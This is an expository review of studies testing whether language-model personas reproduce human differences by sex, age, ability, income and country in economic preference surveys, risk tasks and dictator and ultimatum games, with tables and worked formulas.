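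GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 9 of the 18 findings. GPT-4.1 mini and the first run of GPT-4o mini reproduced the most, 14 each, even though a script fault had removed the zeros from the GPT-4o mini run's self-ratings. The last two versions to answer reproduced fewer. GPT-4o reproduced 12 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 10, or 11 counting a case where age has no clear effect on trust in either data set. Together, the eight versions reproduced 36 of 48 results for sex, 41 of 48 for ability and only 17 or 18 of 48 for age.

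The personas may reproduce the sex difference in patience for the wrong reason. In the simple comparison of women with men, all eight versions match the GPS in making women less patient. In the regressions, only three do, and the other five make women slightly *more* patient than men of the same age, ability and country. Mathematics probably explains the change. If women rate their mathematics lower than men do on average, a model that ties patience closely to mathematics will make women less patient on average, even if being a woman does not itself lower patience in the model.

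Take Gemini 2.0 Flash. It adds 0.07 to a woman's patience score compared with a similar man's, and takes away 0.17 for every point less in mathematics, where the real data show only 0.03. If women rated themselves half a point lower on average (an invented figure), the simulated gap would be

0.07 − 0.5 × 0.17 = −0.015

so the simulated women would end up a little less patient than the men after all. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the model knows something about women and patience, when it has in fact applied a strong belief about mathematics to people who happen to be women.

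The same mechanism would explain the poor result for positive reciprocity. Real women repay kindness slightly more than comparable men do, by 0.05, and most versions also show a small difference in that direction or none. But they also link positive reciprocity to mathematics, usually more strongly than in reality, which is enough to make the average simulated woman score lower on reciprocity than the average simulated man.

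So the sex gap depends on which other traits the persona contains. The same model will produce a different gap if the prompt leaves out ability, and neither gap is the "true" measure of how the model represents women.

### Where age goes wrong

The regression coefficients for age are hard to read on their own. They become clearer when one works out the difference they imply between a person of 60 and an otherwise similar person of 20. For altruism in the GPS, for example, the coefficients are 0.03 for age and −0.01 for its square, with age counted in hundreds of years. The difference is

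0.03 × (0.6 − 0.2) − 0.01 × (0.6² − 0.2²) ≈ 0.01

or practically nothing. The table gives this difference for the real respondents and for three of the models. The signs matter more here than the sizes.

| Score at 60 minus score at 20 | Real | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | −0.43 | −1.03 | −1.05 | −0.78 |
| Patience | −0.18 | −0.14 | +0.01 | −0.12 |
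| Negative reciprocity | −0.30 | −0.57 | −0.43 | −0.18 |
| Positive reciprocity | +0.05 | +0.42 | +0.32 | +0.25 |
| Altruism | +0.01 | +0.48 | +0.41 | +0.15 |
| Trust | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

The models reproduce the declines with age in risk-taking and in the wish for revenge. Their main error is that simulated people of 60 are more generous and more willing to return a favour than simulated people of 20, when real people of these ages are about the same on both. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini show almost no difference in altruism between the two ages, but the error is common enough to explain why altruism and positive reciprocity score so badly in the simple comparison of old and young.

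The regressions show a second kind of error, which comparing the old with the young misses. In the real data, willingness to punish unfairness falls throughout adult life. In GPT-4o's answers it rises until about 30 before falling, and in GPT-4.1 mini's it rises until about 40. The old are less willing to punish than the young in all eight versions, but none reproduces the real pattern across ages. Trust rises gently with age in the real data, but in GPT-4o's answers it falls until about 36 and then rises.

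A model can pass the test and still get the age pattern wrong. Positive reciprocity in the GPS rises with age, peaks at about 45 and then falls, and seven of the eight versions pass because their coefficients have the right signs. But the peak is at about 63 for GPT-4o and at 103 for DeepSeek V3, whose simulated people therefore show no decline within a normal lifespan. A researcher studying middle age or the years around retirement could draw the wrong conclusions from a model that had passed.

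Based on these age results, simulated comparisons of young and old adults seem fairly safe for risk-taking, less so for patience, and unsafe for generosity. The virtual GPS gives little reason for confidence in conclusions that depend on how preferences vary between those ages.

### Risk and investment

The GPS measures attitudes to risk in only one way, with a series of choices and a self-rating. Other researchers have used different questions, and the size of the gap between simulated women and men depends heavily on the question.

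*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* tested Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, two small models from 2024, on three tasks using the same 400 invented personas. In the easiest task, the model classified each persona as a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investor. Llama classified 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse, and OLMo classified 90% and 16%. Both models also rated the oldest group as the most risk-averse. Llama's share rose from 54% for personas in their twenties to 72% for those in their fifties.

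The direction of the difference agrees with the GPS and with much earlier research on people. But in the GPS, women's willingness to take risks is only 0.17 standard deviations below men's. With a gap of that size and a normal distribution, if 24.5% of men counted as risk-averse, about 30% of women would.

In the next task, the model divided ten dollars between an American share fund and government bonds on the persona's behalf, after reading the average return and volatility of both. The gap between men and women was smaller than in the previous task. Using returns from 2000 to 2023, Llama put $6.33 into shares for the average man and $5.11 for the average woman, while OLMo put in $7.13 and $6.50. Llama had called almost all the women risk-averse, but it still put more than half of their money into shares on average. Age made little difference until the last group. Llama invested $6.23 in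 shares for personas in their forties and $4.31 for those in their fifties.

In both models, the personas also invested less when the figures came from recessions. The average woman simulated by Llama then put $3.19 into shares, and the average man $4.43. The choices therefore depended on the economic information as well as the persona.

In the hardest task the gap disappeared. The model had to compare a gamble, such as a 30% chance of $200 and otherwise $100, with seven sure sums between $100 and $200, and accept or reject each sum. The point at which it stops accepting shows what the gamble is worth to the persona. From many such points the researchers estimated the parameters of prospect theory, a standard account of choice under risk developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory the value *v* of an outcome *x* is

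*v*(*x*) = *x*^α for gains

*v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^β for losses

and a separate function converts the stated probabilities into the weights that people actually attach to them. A lower α means more caution about gains. A λ above 1 means that losses hurt more than equal gains please, which is the usual finding for people.

Llama's α was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women, and OLMo's was 1.005 for both. The age groups hardly differed in α either. Llama's λ was about 0.5, so its personas weighted losses about half as much as gains, whatever their sex. OLMo's three parameters were all close to 1, which is roughly what a model would produce if it ignored the persona and compared each sure sum with the gamble's expected value. The prompt supplied that value ("The expected value of the prospect is 130 dollars").

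The researchers conclude that the models cannot use demographic traits in a complicated decision. This may be true of two models of this size, but the prompt also made it easy to calculate an answer instead of using the traits. Either way, a model that can describe a group does not necessarily use that description when it chooses in the group's place.

Another difficulty is that each of these personas is a short biography written by a third model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and includes a job, hobbies and political views along with the person's sex and age. One of them, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai, enters hacking contests, follows the stock market and is interested in day trading. If Qwen gives such interests to men more often than to women, Llama may be reacting to the day trading rather than to the person's sex. And because the 400 people are invented, only the direction of the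 gap can be compared with reality. The virtual GPS avoids both problems, but its personas contain very little detail.

### Lotteries in four cities

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* bases its personas on real people, 1,307 participants in surveys that other researchers had carried out in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. It gives GPT-4o and o1-mini (both from 2024) each participant's age, sex, education, monthly income and city, and the model then predicts that person's choices in nine or ten lotteries.

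In Nanjing, participants chose ten times between a safer draw, with prizes of 2 or 1.6, and a riskier one, with prizes of 3.85 or 0.1. The chance of the higher prize in each draw rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches to the riskier draw at the fifth choice, and a cautious person switches later. The tenth choice tests whether participants understood the task, because the riskier draw then pays 3.85 for certain and the safer one pays 2.

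The researchers summarise all choices in one number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion *r*. The usual formula for the satisfaction *u* that a person gets from a sum *x* is

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*r*) / (1 − *r*)

A person with *r* = 0 considers only the average payoff, and a higher *r* means more caution. One lottery in the Hong Kong survey offered an even chance of 50 or 2,000, averaging 1,025. A person with *r* = 0.5 would value it at only about 671, so they would take a sure 800 instead but turn down a sure 600. The survey included both of these offers.

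Both models were more risk-averse than the people they simulated, but o1-mini was closer to them. Both were less accurate with Chinese prompts than with English ones, though the switch affected o1-mini less. The Chinese prompt was translated from the English one, so an awkward translation could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

Llama and OLMo tended to make risk-seeking choices, while GPT-4o and o1-mini tended to make risk-averse ones. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but each model seems to have an overall risk preference that affects every persona. A researcher may therefore find that women are more cautious than men, as expected, but get the wrong level of caution for both groups.

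These surveys are less useful for studying differences *within* cities than their number of participants suggests. The Dhaka sample consists mostly of taxi drivers, all of them men and none with a university degree, so there is no sex gap to reproduce. The Sydney sample has only 64 people, four-fifths of them men. That leaves Nanjing, with 145 people, and Hong Kong, with 997. The prompt may also have made personas more alike, because it told the model to weigh "the expected income with the potential risks" before answering. Real people don't always do this, and those who do may differ in age and schooling from those who don't.

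*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one stable set of preferences could explain all of GPT's decisions when it divided budgets in four areas: risk, time, giving to others, and food. Someone who chooses bundle of goods A when they could afford bundle B, and later chooses B when they could afford A, fails this test. GPT's decisions passed more often than those of human participants in a parallel experiment.

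This result applies to models from 2023, and high consistency does not show that a model simulates respondents accurately. A model that gave every persona the same perfectly consistent preferences would score well on consistency but reproduce no group differences. It would also misrepresent the real participants, whose choices are sometimes inconsistent.

### Income

The virtual GPS could not test for differences by income because its prompt did not include income. The team took its personas from the public GPS file and had no access to the full Gallup World Poll data, which contain further background variables, so it could neither add these variables to the personas nor check results that depend on them. The omission may also have affected the results for other traits. Apart from the region, mathematical ability was the only hint of schooling or social position in the prompt, which could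 be one reason why the models rely on it so heavily.

Income is also harder to simulate than sex or age. Everyone in a country hears the same GPS offer, but €100 today may matter little to a well-off respondent and cover a week's food for a poor one. If the poor respondent takes it instead of €154 next year, the survey counts the choice as impatience, although the reason may be need. A model's predictions have to account correctly for the effect of need and for whether a given monthly income is high or low in Dhaka or Sydney.

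The study of the four cities comes closest to testing whether personas reproduce differences by income, since its personas include monthly income and its participants are real. But its conclusions are about overall risk aversion in each city, not the difference between rich and poor. The Dhaka drivers could not have shown such a difference because they all earned nearly the same amount. The prompt also included age, education and income together, so isolating the effect of income would require further runs that change one trait at a time.

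Research on well-being suggests that personas might reproduce the direction of differences between groups. *Simulating human well being with large language models* gave four models the profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and compared the simulated well-being with what these people had reported. The simulated answers followed the known patterns, including those for income and health. However, they were less accurate than ordinary regressions, and the errors were largest in countries underrepresented in the models' training data.

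The comparison was uneven because the regressions were trained on the survey's own answers and the language models were not. An experiment in the same work gives more cause for doubt, because it found that the language models relied on superficial associations between words. "High income" and "satisfied" often occur together in texts, which may be enough for a model to simulate rich people as satisfied. It is less clear what such associations would produce for negative reciprocity or patience, where popular ideas about the rich conflict.

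The more recent *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) addresses a different question that is easily confused with this one. In this study, a roughly representative group of Americans read two life stories at a time and chose the life they would rather have, and GPT-5.4 chose between the same stories. The stories differed in income, length of life, working conditions and other features. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, and the value it placed on several of these features was close to the value people placed on them.

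That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with people more often than they agree with one another. This is also why normalised accuracy can exceed one. In addition, income here is a feature of the lives on offer, not of the person choosing between them. The instructions described the model only as an American adult, so rich and poor Americans could disagree sharply about the value of a higher income without affecting the result.

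## Do personas play economic games as real groups do?

Mostly they don't. In the dictator game, a persona's age, sex, education or marital status usually makes no measurable difference to how much the model gives. Details of the situation, such as whether the two players will meet afterwards, affect the amount much more reliably. Evidence on demographic personas in the ultimatum and trust games is scarce.

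### What real people give

Christoph Engel's *Dictator games*, a meta-study first published in 2011, covers more than a hundred experiments. On average, people give away about 28% of the money, but the amounts vary widely. About 36% give nothing, 17% give half, 5% give everything, and the remaining roughly two in five give some other amount.

Women give 5.8 percentage points more than men in Engel's data. *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game* (Doñate-Buendía, García-Gallego and Petrović, 2022) found a difference in the same direction across 136 experimental conditions, although women gave less than men when the other player was a close friend or relative. Older people give more than younger ones. Income has no settled benchmark, because some studies find that richer people give more and others find the opposite. People give a smaller share when the sum is larger.

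The age result doesn't match the GPS, in which 60-year-olds and 20-year-olds are almost equally altruistic, so a simulation can match the age pattern on one measure without matching it on the other.

FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2014 re-analysis that found Engel's results robust with one exception. In some versions of the game, the player may also take money from the other person. Engel found no significant effect of this option, but the re-analysis did, and other experiments show that people give less when they have it.

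### Ten models, ten thousand games each

In the most detailed test of personas in the game, *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) had ten models play 10,000 games each. The models were three sizes of Llama 3.1, two each of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. All of them now have stronger successors.

Each game began with a new American persona. A program drew nine traits at random: age (from 20 to 60), sex, education, marital status, race, Hispanic origin, household income, occupation and industry. It added one of the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a personality questionnaire. Drawing the traits at random keeps the effect of one, such as education, from being mixed up with that of another, such as age. Because the personas are invented, Ma could compare only the direction of an effect with human results.

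Both players started with the same sum, between $10 and $100. The model's player then received that sum again and decided how much of the extra money to pass on. In some games it could also take money from the other player. The instructions described the other player as a stranger, a stranger the model's player would meet after the game, or a friend. The model had to state the amount transferred, a reason and both players' final payments, and Ma discarded every game in which the payments didn't add up. That left about 96% of GPT-4o's games but only 5% of those from the smallest Qwen model.

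For each model separately, Ma then ran a regression of the form

share given = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × age + *b*₂ × female + … + *c*₁ × friend + *c*₂ × take + … + error

and compared the sign of each coefficient with what studies of people had found. The next table groups the results by the kind of influence. It includes an eleventh model, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B, which Ma added in May 2025. Each row covers four influences and eleven models, so it adds up to 44.

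| What varied | Same direction as in people | Opposite direction | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, marital status | 14 | 4 | 26 |
| Four dimensions of personality | 24 | 2 | 18 |
| Friend, later meeting, option to take, size of the sum | 30 | 3 | 11 |

When a demographic trait affected the gift, the effect usually went in the same direction as in real groups. Women personas were more generous than men in five models and less generous in none. Education had an effect in the correct direction in seven models. Where models failed to match real groups, the trait usually had no detectable effect. The match was worst for age, since no model made older personas more generous and two made them less generous.

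GPT-4o is the extreme case. None of its demographic or personality traits had a significant effect, and it matched people only in giving more before a later meeting and less when it could take. Too little data can hardly be the reason. If its gifts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an invented figure), the standard error of the difference between women and men over 9,561 games would be

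2 × 25 / √9,561 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

A gap as large as the human one of 5.8 points would have been impossible to miss.

In the virtual GPS, GPT-4o produced an age difference in altruism that real respondents don't show, even though it missed the age difference that real players show in the game.

Ma also asked the models to predict what a person with the given profile would do, rather than answer as that person. This barely helped. GPT-4o then matched people on four influences instead of two, while the two larger Llama models matched on ten each. So reluctance to play a role can't be the main reason for GPT-4o's poor result.

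The models also did not spread their gifts as people do, and most of them gave either nothing or half. Model size did not predict performance, since the smallest Llama model matched people on eight influences and the middle one on seven.

Ma concludes that merely giving a model a human-like identity does not make it behave like a human. For demographic traits in these models, the evidence supports this. But the test is less exact than the count of matches suggests, because some of the human benchmarks are weak:

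- The expected effect of marriage comes largely from research on charitable giving and other helpful behaviour outside the dictator game.
- Ma derived the expected effects of the Myers–Briggs types from findings on a different set of personality traits, the Big Five.
- The regression gives one average effect for sex, although about a third of the games were between friends, where real women tend to give less than men. A model that had learned the full human pattern would therefore show a smaller average gap.

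The assessment of individual models is also debatable. Ma describes DeepSeek-R1-70B as no more human-like than the others, yet it matched the direction of the human effect for ten of the twelve influences where that direction is known, tying with the largest Llama model for first place.

### Personas and the equal split

Newer models produce similar results. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper completed in December 2025, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested open models that run on modest hardware. In their version of the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so A has no reason to fear a refusal.

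Without a persona, most models offered close to half the pot. Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. Some of the equal splits depended on whether the model was playing or advising. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% when it was Player A, but recommended offering about 1% when it advised Player A. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

The team then took 60 personas from Nemotron-Personas, which Nvidia released in June 2025. It is a set of invented Americans whose makeup follows that of the real population. One of them is Kayla, a married 54-year-old secretary who balances tradition with curiosity and mentors younger colleagues. Seven models each played about 25,000 games with these personas, or roughly 400 per persona.

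Cook and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in offers was explained by which persona was playing. This share is an upper limit on the influence of any demographic trait, because it includes the effect of everything in the persona's description. It was 65% for Gemma 3 and between 1% and 6% for the other six models.

In six models, the offers of one persona differed from each other almost as much as the offers of different personas. This would be unsurprising if the personas contained only sex and age, but they describe individuals with a name, a job and a character. Sixty real people would presumably each be more consistent in their offers.

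The persona did change the justification. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% of the pot, with the justification that an experienced accountant values fairness and balance. A researcher who read such explanations could easily think that the persona had produced the decision.

Personas also changed Gemma 3's offers. It gave nothing without a persona and more with one, and it gave less when the persona had studied business, education or a technical subject. But moving the same description from the general instructions to the question changed its offers by 18.5 percentage points on average, about three times the difference between real women's and men's offers.

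### How strong is the aversion to inequality?

To compare the equal split with human behaviour, Cook and colleagues used a formula based on the work of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In their account, people care about money but also dislike unequal outcomes, both when they are ahead and when they are behind. If Player A offers a share *p* of the pot, the value of the outcome to A is

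*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − α × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β × max(2*p* − 1, 0)

The first term is the money that A keeps. The second subtracts something when A ends up with more than B, and α determines how much. The third does the same when A ends up with less. Cook and colleagues add a random term, so the best offer is the most likely one but other offers are possible.

Suppose the pot is $100. The table compares a mild aversion to being ahead, α = 0.42, with a strong one, α = 1.8.

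| Offer | Value with α = 0.42 | Value with α = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 − 0.42 × 100 = 58 | 100 − 1.8 × 100 = −80 |
| $25 | 75 − 0.42 × 50 = 54 | 75 − 1.8 × 50 = −15 |
| $50 | 50 | 50 |

The first player does best by keeping everything, and the second by splitting equally. The best choice changes at α = 0.5 because each extra dollar offered costs A one dollar and reduces the difference between the players by two. A is never better off offering more than half, because that costs money and creates a new inequality.

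Cook and colleagues take the human average for α, 0.42 after conversion from logarithms, from a meta-study by Nunnari and Pozzi. They estimate α at 1.8 for the smallest Mistral model. Their estimates for all the models range from 1.5 (Phi-4) to 3.7 (OLMo 2), except for Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.17. They could not estimate α for Gemma 3 because its offers never varied.

Fehr and Schmidt used the two letters the other way round, with β for the dislike of being ahead. If the human averages follow that convention, the right benchmark for the models' α is the other number that Cook and colleagues quote, which converts to 0.49. The conclusion holds either way, because both numbers are below 0.5 and nearly all the models' values are far above it.

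These estimates come from models without personas and assign one value to each model, so they do not describe any simulated group. Real people differ from one another, and a human average just below 0.5 is compatible with many people giving half and many giving nothing.

### The starting point varies as well

The split a model starts from depends on the model and on details unrelated to the persona. A researcher therefore can't treat an equal split as a fixed bias and measure how far each persona moves away from it.

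In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier persona studies for ignoring this. They tested eight models from 2023 to 2025 without personas, using ten neutral wordings of the game and repeating each ten times. They varied the amount, the currency and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation). Most models usually split the amount equally, and DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku almost always did. Others were erratic. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away more when the amount was larger, the opposite of what people do, and was far more generous when the currency was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Replacing a short system prompt with the long one from DeepSeek's own product made several models more generous.

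The differences between models are even larger in the ultimatum game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) repeated an experiment in which villagers in north-eastern India had divided sums of up to 20,000 rupees. The original instructions pointed out that a proposer who wants to earn as much as possible should offer the minimum, and the villagers offered 19% on average. With the same instructions, the models' average offers ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45% for GPT-5.1. This 43-point range is about seven times the human sex difference in the dictator game, which is about 6 points.

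Real people offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, but only five of the ten models did. The five included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the problem isn't confined to old models. Researchers can't use the other five models' ultimatum game offers to learn much about how a group weighs generosity against the risk of refusal.

Polachek and colleagues didn't use demographic personas, but they changed the prompt in two similar ways. In half of the games, they told the model that it already owned 493 rupees. Nine of the ten models then offered less, though in some the effect was very small, whereas prior earnings had made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. When the prompt ended with a reminder to respond as a human, seven models offered more. These included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already offered almost twice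 as much as the villagers, so the reminder moved them further from the real humans.

Two older studies used something like personas in these games. In 2023, Aher and co-authors had language models play the ultimatum game under different names, and in 2024, Xie and co-authors had models with invented personas play the trust game. Both studies mainly tested whether typical human behaviour appears at all, which is a much easier test than checking whether simulated women and men, or old and young people, differ by the right amount.

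### Why might games go worse than surveys?

The absence of real money can't by itself explain why personas have less effect in economic games than in simulated surveys, because a model has nothing to gain or lose in either. Researchers have only been able to test how models react to the *stated* sum. People give a smaller share when the sum is larger. In Ma's study, six of eleven models did the same and three did the opposite. In the ultimatum game, only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily lowered the share it offered as the sum rose.

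A better explanation may be that the models know the games from textbooks. GPS questions concern everyday situations and personal traits, whereas many articles describe the dictator and ultimatum games along with their results. Before making an ultimatum offer, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that proposers in "many experiments" tend to offer 30 to 40%. Phi-4 justified a *dictator* offer of 40% by saying that other players commonly accept such offers. That reasoning belongs to the ultimatum game, since a refusal here would have left Phi-4 with the whole pot. If a model answers from the research literature, it will tend to give the typical result for people in general, whatever the persona's age or sex.

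Cook and colleagues tried to test this by disguising the game. In one version, a currency trader chooses what discount to offer an institutional buyer, and keeps the full value if the buyer declines. The arithmetic is the same as in the dictator game, but most offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to exactly zero. The models' written reasoning also referred less to the literature.

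This is suggestive, but the disguise removed the idea of sharing a windfall with another person as well as the textbook example. Many generous people would see no reason to give a bank a discount. The team acknowledges that it did not separate knowledge from preferences. A better disguise would keep two people and a gift, and change only the features that could let a model recognise the experiment.

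The third explanation is that training models to be helpful and agreeable teaches them to choose the fair answer whatever persona they are given. Ma adds that efforts to remove stereotypes may have removed real group differences from GPT-4o along with false ones. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. The first does not easily explain Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which had such training but gave almost nothing in the dictator game.

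Cook and colleagues showed that these models can make offers other than an equal split. They recorded a model's internal activity for pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called for self-interest or fairness, then added the difference back in while the model played. Depending on the sign and strength of the added difference, offers moved towards zero or towards half, and at extreme strength even Gemma 3 moved away from zero. The experiment does not show whether the original preference for half came from the training text or from later tuning. Testing that would require running the same personas on a base model and on its chat-tuned version, which none of these four studies did.

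The answer format may also be a simpler reason, though nobody seems to have tested this. On a self-rating from 0 to 10, a model can express a slight difference between two groups by moving one step. The dictator game has two obvious answers, nothing and half, and a model that is almost certain to choose half would have to pick an odd amount such as 53% to make women slightly more generous. The investment study with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B fits this idea, since the gap between men and women was large when the models labelled the personas and vanished when they compared sums. A test could have the model choose its gift from a few widely spaced amounts, none of them exactly half, to see whether the differences between personas return.

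## Do personas reproduce differences between countries?

Personas reproduce differences between countries much less well than differences by sex, age or ability. In *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (the virtual GPS), the simulated respondents matched real individuals modestly, but their country averages bore little resemblance to the real ones. Averaging usually improves a simulation's match with real data because it cancels out noise in individual answers, but here it made the match worse.

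*The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, a paper on the human GPS, reports that these averages follow economic, institutional and geographic patterns. Economists care about the averages because of these patterns. A simulation that misses the patterns is of little use for explaining why countries differ.

### Cultures compared

The virtual GPS team compared groups of countries the same way it had compared women with men. It used 15 published scales that score national cultures. Two come from the World Values Survey, six from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede and seven from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For each scale, the team divided the countries into a high and a low half, then checked whether the real and simulated gaps between the halves agreed.

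Of the 720 country comparisons, 49.6% agreed, compared with 77.1% for sex, age and ability. If we count only the sign of each gap, 57.9% agreed, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The next table breaks down both results by preference.

| Preference | Agreement on sex, age and ability | Agreement on culture |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 95.8% | 67.5% |
| Patience | 100% | 57.5% |
| Altruism | 70.8% | 60.8% |
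| Trust | 66.7% | 48.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| Negative reciprocity | 91.7% | 30.0% |

Accuracy falls most for negative reciprocity. The models correctly make men and young people more willing to punish unfairness, but they misidentify the countries where people are most willing to do so. Surprisingly, only one of the eight model versions matched the real gap in patience between countries in the upper and lower halves of Hofstede's long-term orientation scale, even though that scale sounds almost like a measure of patience.

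The gaps between cultures also vary widely from one version to another. The rank correlation between two versions' cultural gaps averages 0.30, compared with 0.815 for their demographic gaps. The sex and age gaps are more consistent across versions, though they are sometimes wrong.

### Thirty-five findings about countries

A stricter test checked whether simulations reproduce 35 published correlations between countries' preferences and other characteristics, such as wealth, latitude or the strength of family ties. A simulation reproduces a correlation if the simulated correlation has the same sign and is significant at the 10% level.

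The most prominent of these findings, from *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde et al., 2022), is that people in richer countries are more patient. The correlation between average patience and the logarithm of GDP per capita (national output per person) is 0.63. The table shows the same correlation for each version, along with that version's results for all 35 findings. A finding counts as reversed if the simulated correlation is significant but has the wrong sign.

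| Model version | Patience and log GDP per capita | Findings reproduced | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.63 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.06 | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.04 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, English prompts | 0.25 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.07 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.17 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.29 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.03 | 1 | 5 |

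Random country averages would reproduce about 5% of the findings, or fewer than two of the 35, and reverse as many. Together the eight versions reproduced 53 of 280 and reversed 28. That is better than chance, but about a third of the clear correlations in the simulations had the wrong sign.

Only two versions reproduced the link between patience and wealth, and both made it much too weak. National wealth accounts for 40% (0.63²) of the variation in average patience among real countries, but only 8% (0.29²) in GPT-4o's answers. In five versions, patience and wealth are practically unrelated. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, people in richer countries are *less* patient, and this relationship is statistically significant.

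Real trust rises with a country's distance from the equator (a correlation of 0.28), but the trust simulated by GPT-4o, the best version overall, falls (−0.52). GPT-4o's country averages for trust are also unrelated to the levels in the World Values Survey, although researchers and journalists have written about those levels for decades.

The most widely reproduced finding is that people are more altruistic where family ties are strong. Six versions show it, but all six exaggerate it, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.57 compared with 0.27 in the real data. Perhaps generosity fits the popular image of a close-knit society.

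Success with demographic groups is no guide to any of this. GPT-4o mini shared first place on the 18 findings about sex, age and ability, and came last here. (It did better with English prompts.)

### Right differences, wrong averages

A simulated score has a part that depends on the country and a part that depends on the person:

score of person *i* in country *c* = *m*_c + *b* × (traits of *i*) + remainder

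Here *m*_c is the country's general level and *b* is the effect of traits such as age. A correlation within one country depends on *b* but not on *m*_c, because *m*_c is the same for everyone there. The ranking of countries depends mainly on *m*_c. A model can therefore get *b* roughly right and *m*_c badly wrong, as in this invented example.

| Group | Real patience | Simulated patience |
|---|---|---|
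| Country A, good at maths | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Country A, poor at maths | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Country B, good at maths | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Country B, poor at maths | −0.5 | 0.1 |

In both Country A and Country B, people who are good at maths are 0.2 more patient than those who are not, in reality and in the simulation. But people in Country A are actually 0.8 more patient than people in Country B, while the simulation makes them 0.3 less patient. Checking each country separately would not reveal this error.

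The virtual GPS data fit this description. On average, the link between simulated and real scores did not weaken when the researchers held country constant. It would have weakened if the models had placed countries correctly, because nationality would then have accounted for part of the link. A simulated score one unit higher went with a real score 0.090 units higher before the adjustment and 0.092 after it. For patience, the figure rose from 0.07 to 0.09, so the misplaced country averages had been obscuring some of the agreement. For trust, however, it fell from 0.03 to 0.003, so what little agreement there was came from differences between countries, not between individuals.

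The models consistently put countries in the wrong place. Noise does not explain these errors, because two random halves of the simulated respondents gave almost identical country averages.

Part of the displacement may come from self-rated mathematical ability. Real patience rises by 0.03 for each extra point of self-rated ability, but simulated patience rises by 0.17 to 0.29. If people in one country rated themselves a point higher than people elsewhere, perhaps only because modesty is less customary there, their simulated patience would be as much as 0.29 higher. That is a large shift, since the typical distance of a real country from the world average is only about 0.37. A researcher could test this explanation by giving every persona the same mathematical ability, running the simulation again and checking whether the ranking of countries improves.

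### Do models know which countries are rich?

A model could miss the link between wealth and patience because it lacks usable information about national wealth, or because it doesn't connect wealth with patience. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which covers all 193 UN member states, provides some evidence against the first explanation, at least for newer models.

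The models had to decide on behalf of a user whether to accept money for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. The users differed only in country. The offers ran from $1 to $25 in steps of 50 cents, and the team fitted a curve to the answers to find the amount at which a model switches from no to yes. It repeated this with three wordings of the prompt. The table shows the average switching point for two continents and the share of the variation between countries that three national indicators explain. The patience scores come from an international survey other than the GPS.

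| Model | Africa | Europe | GDP per capita | Mean income | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 64% | 82% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 54% | 84% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 29% | 39% | 16% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 9% | 24% | 7% |

In all five models, the price of an hour was highest for Europeans. Mean income accounts for more than 80% of the variation in that price in DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so their answers evidently reflect good information about national incomes. In the virtual GPS, the patience simulated by DeepSeek V3, an earlier model, was almost independent of GDP. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that a model's answers may link income to the price of an hour without linking it to the willingness to wait.

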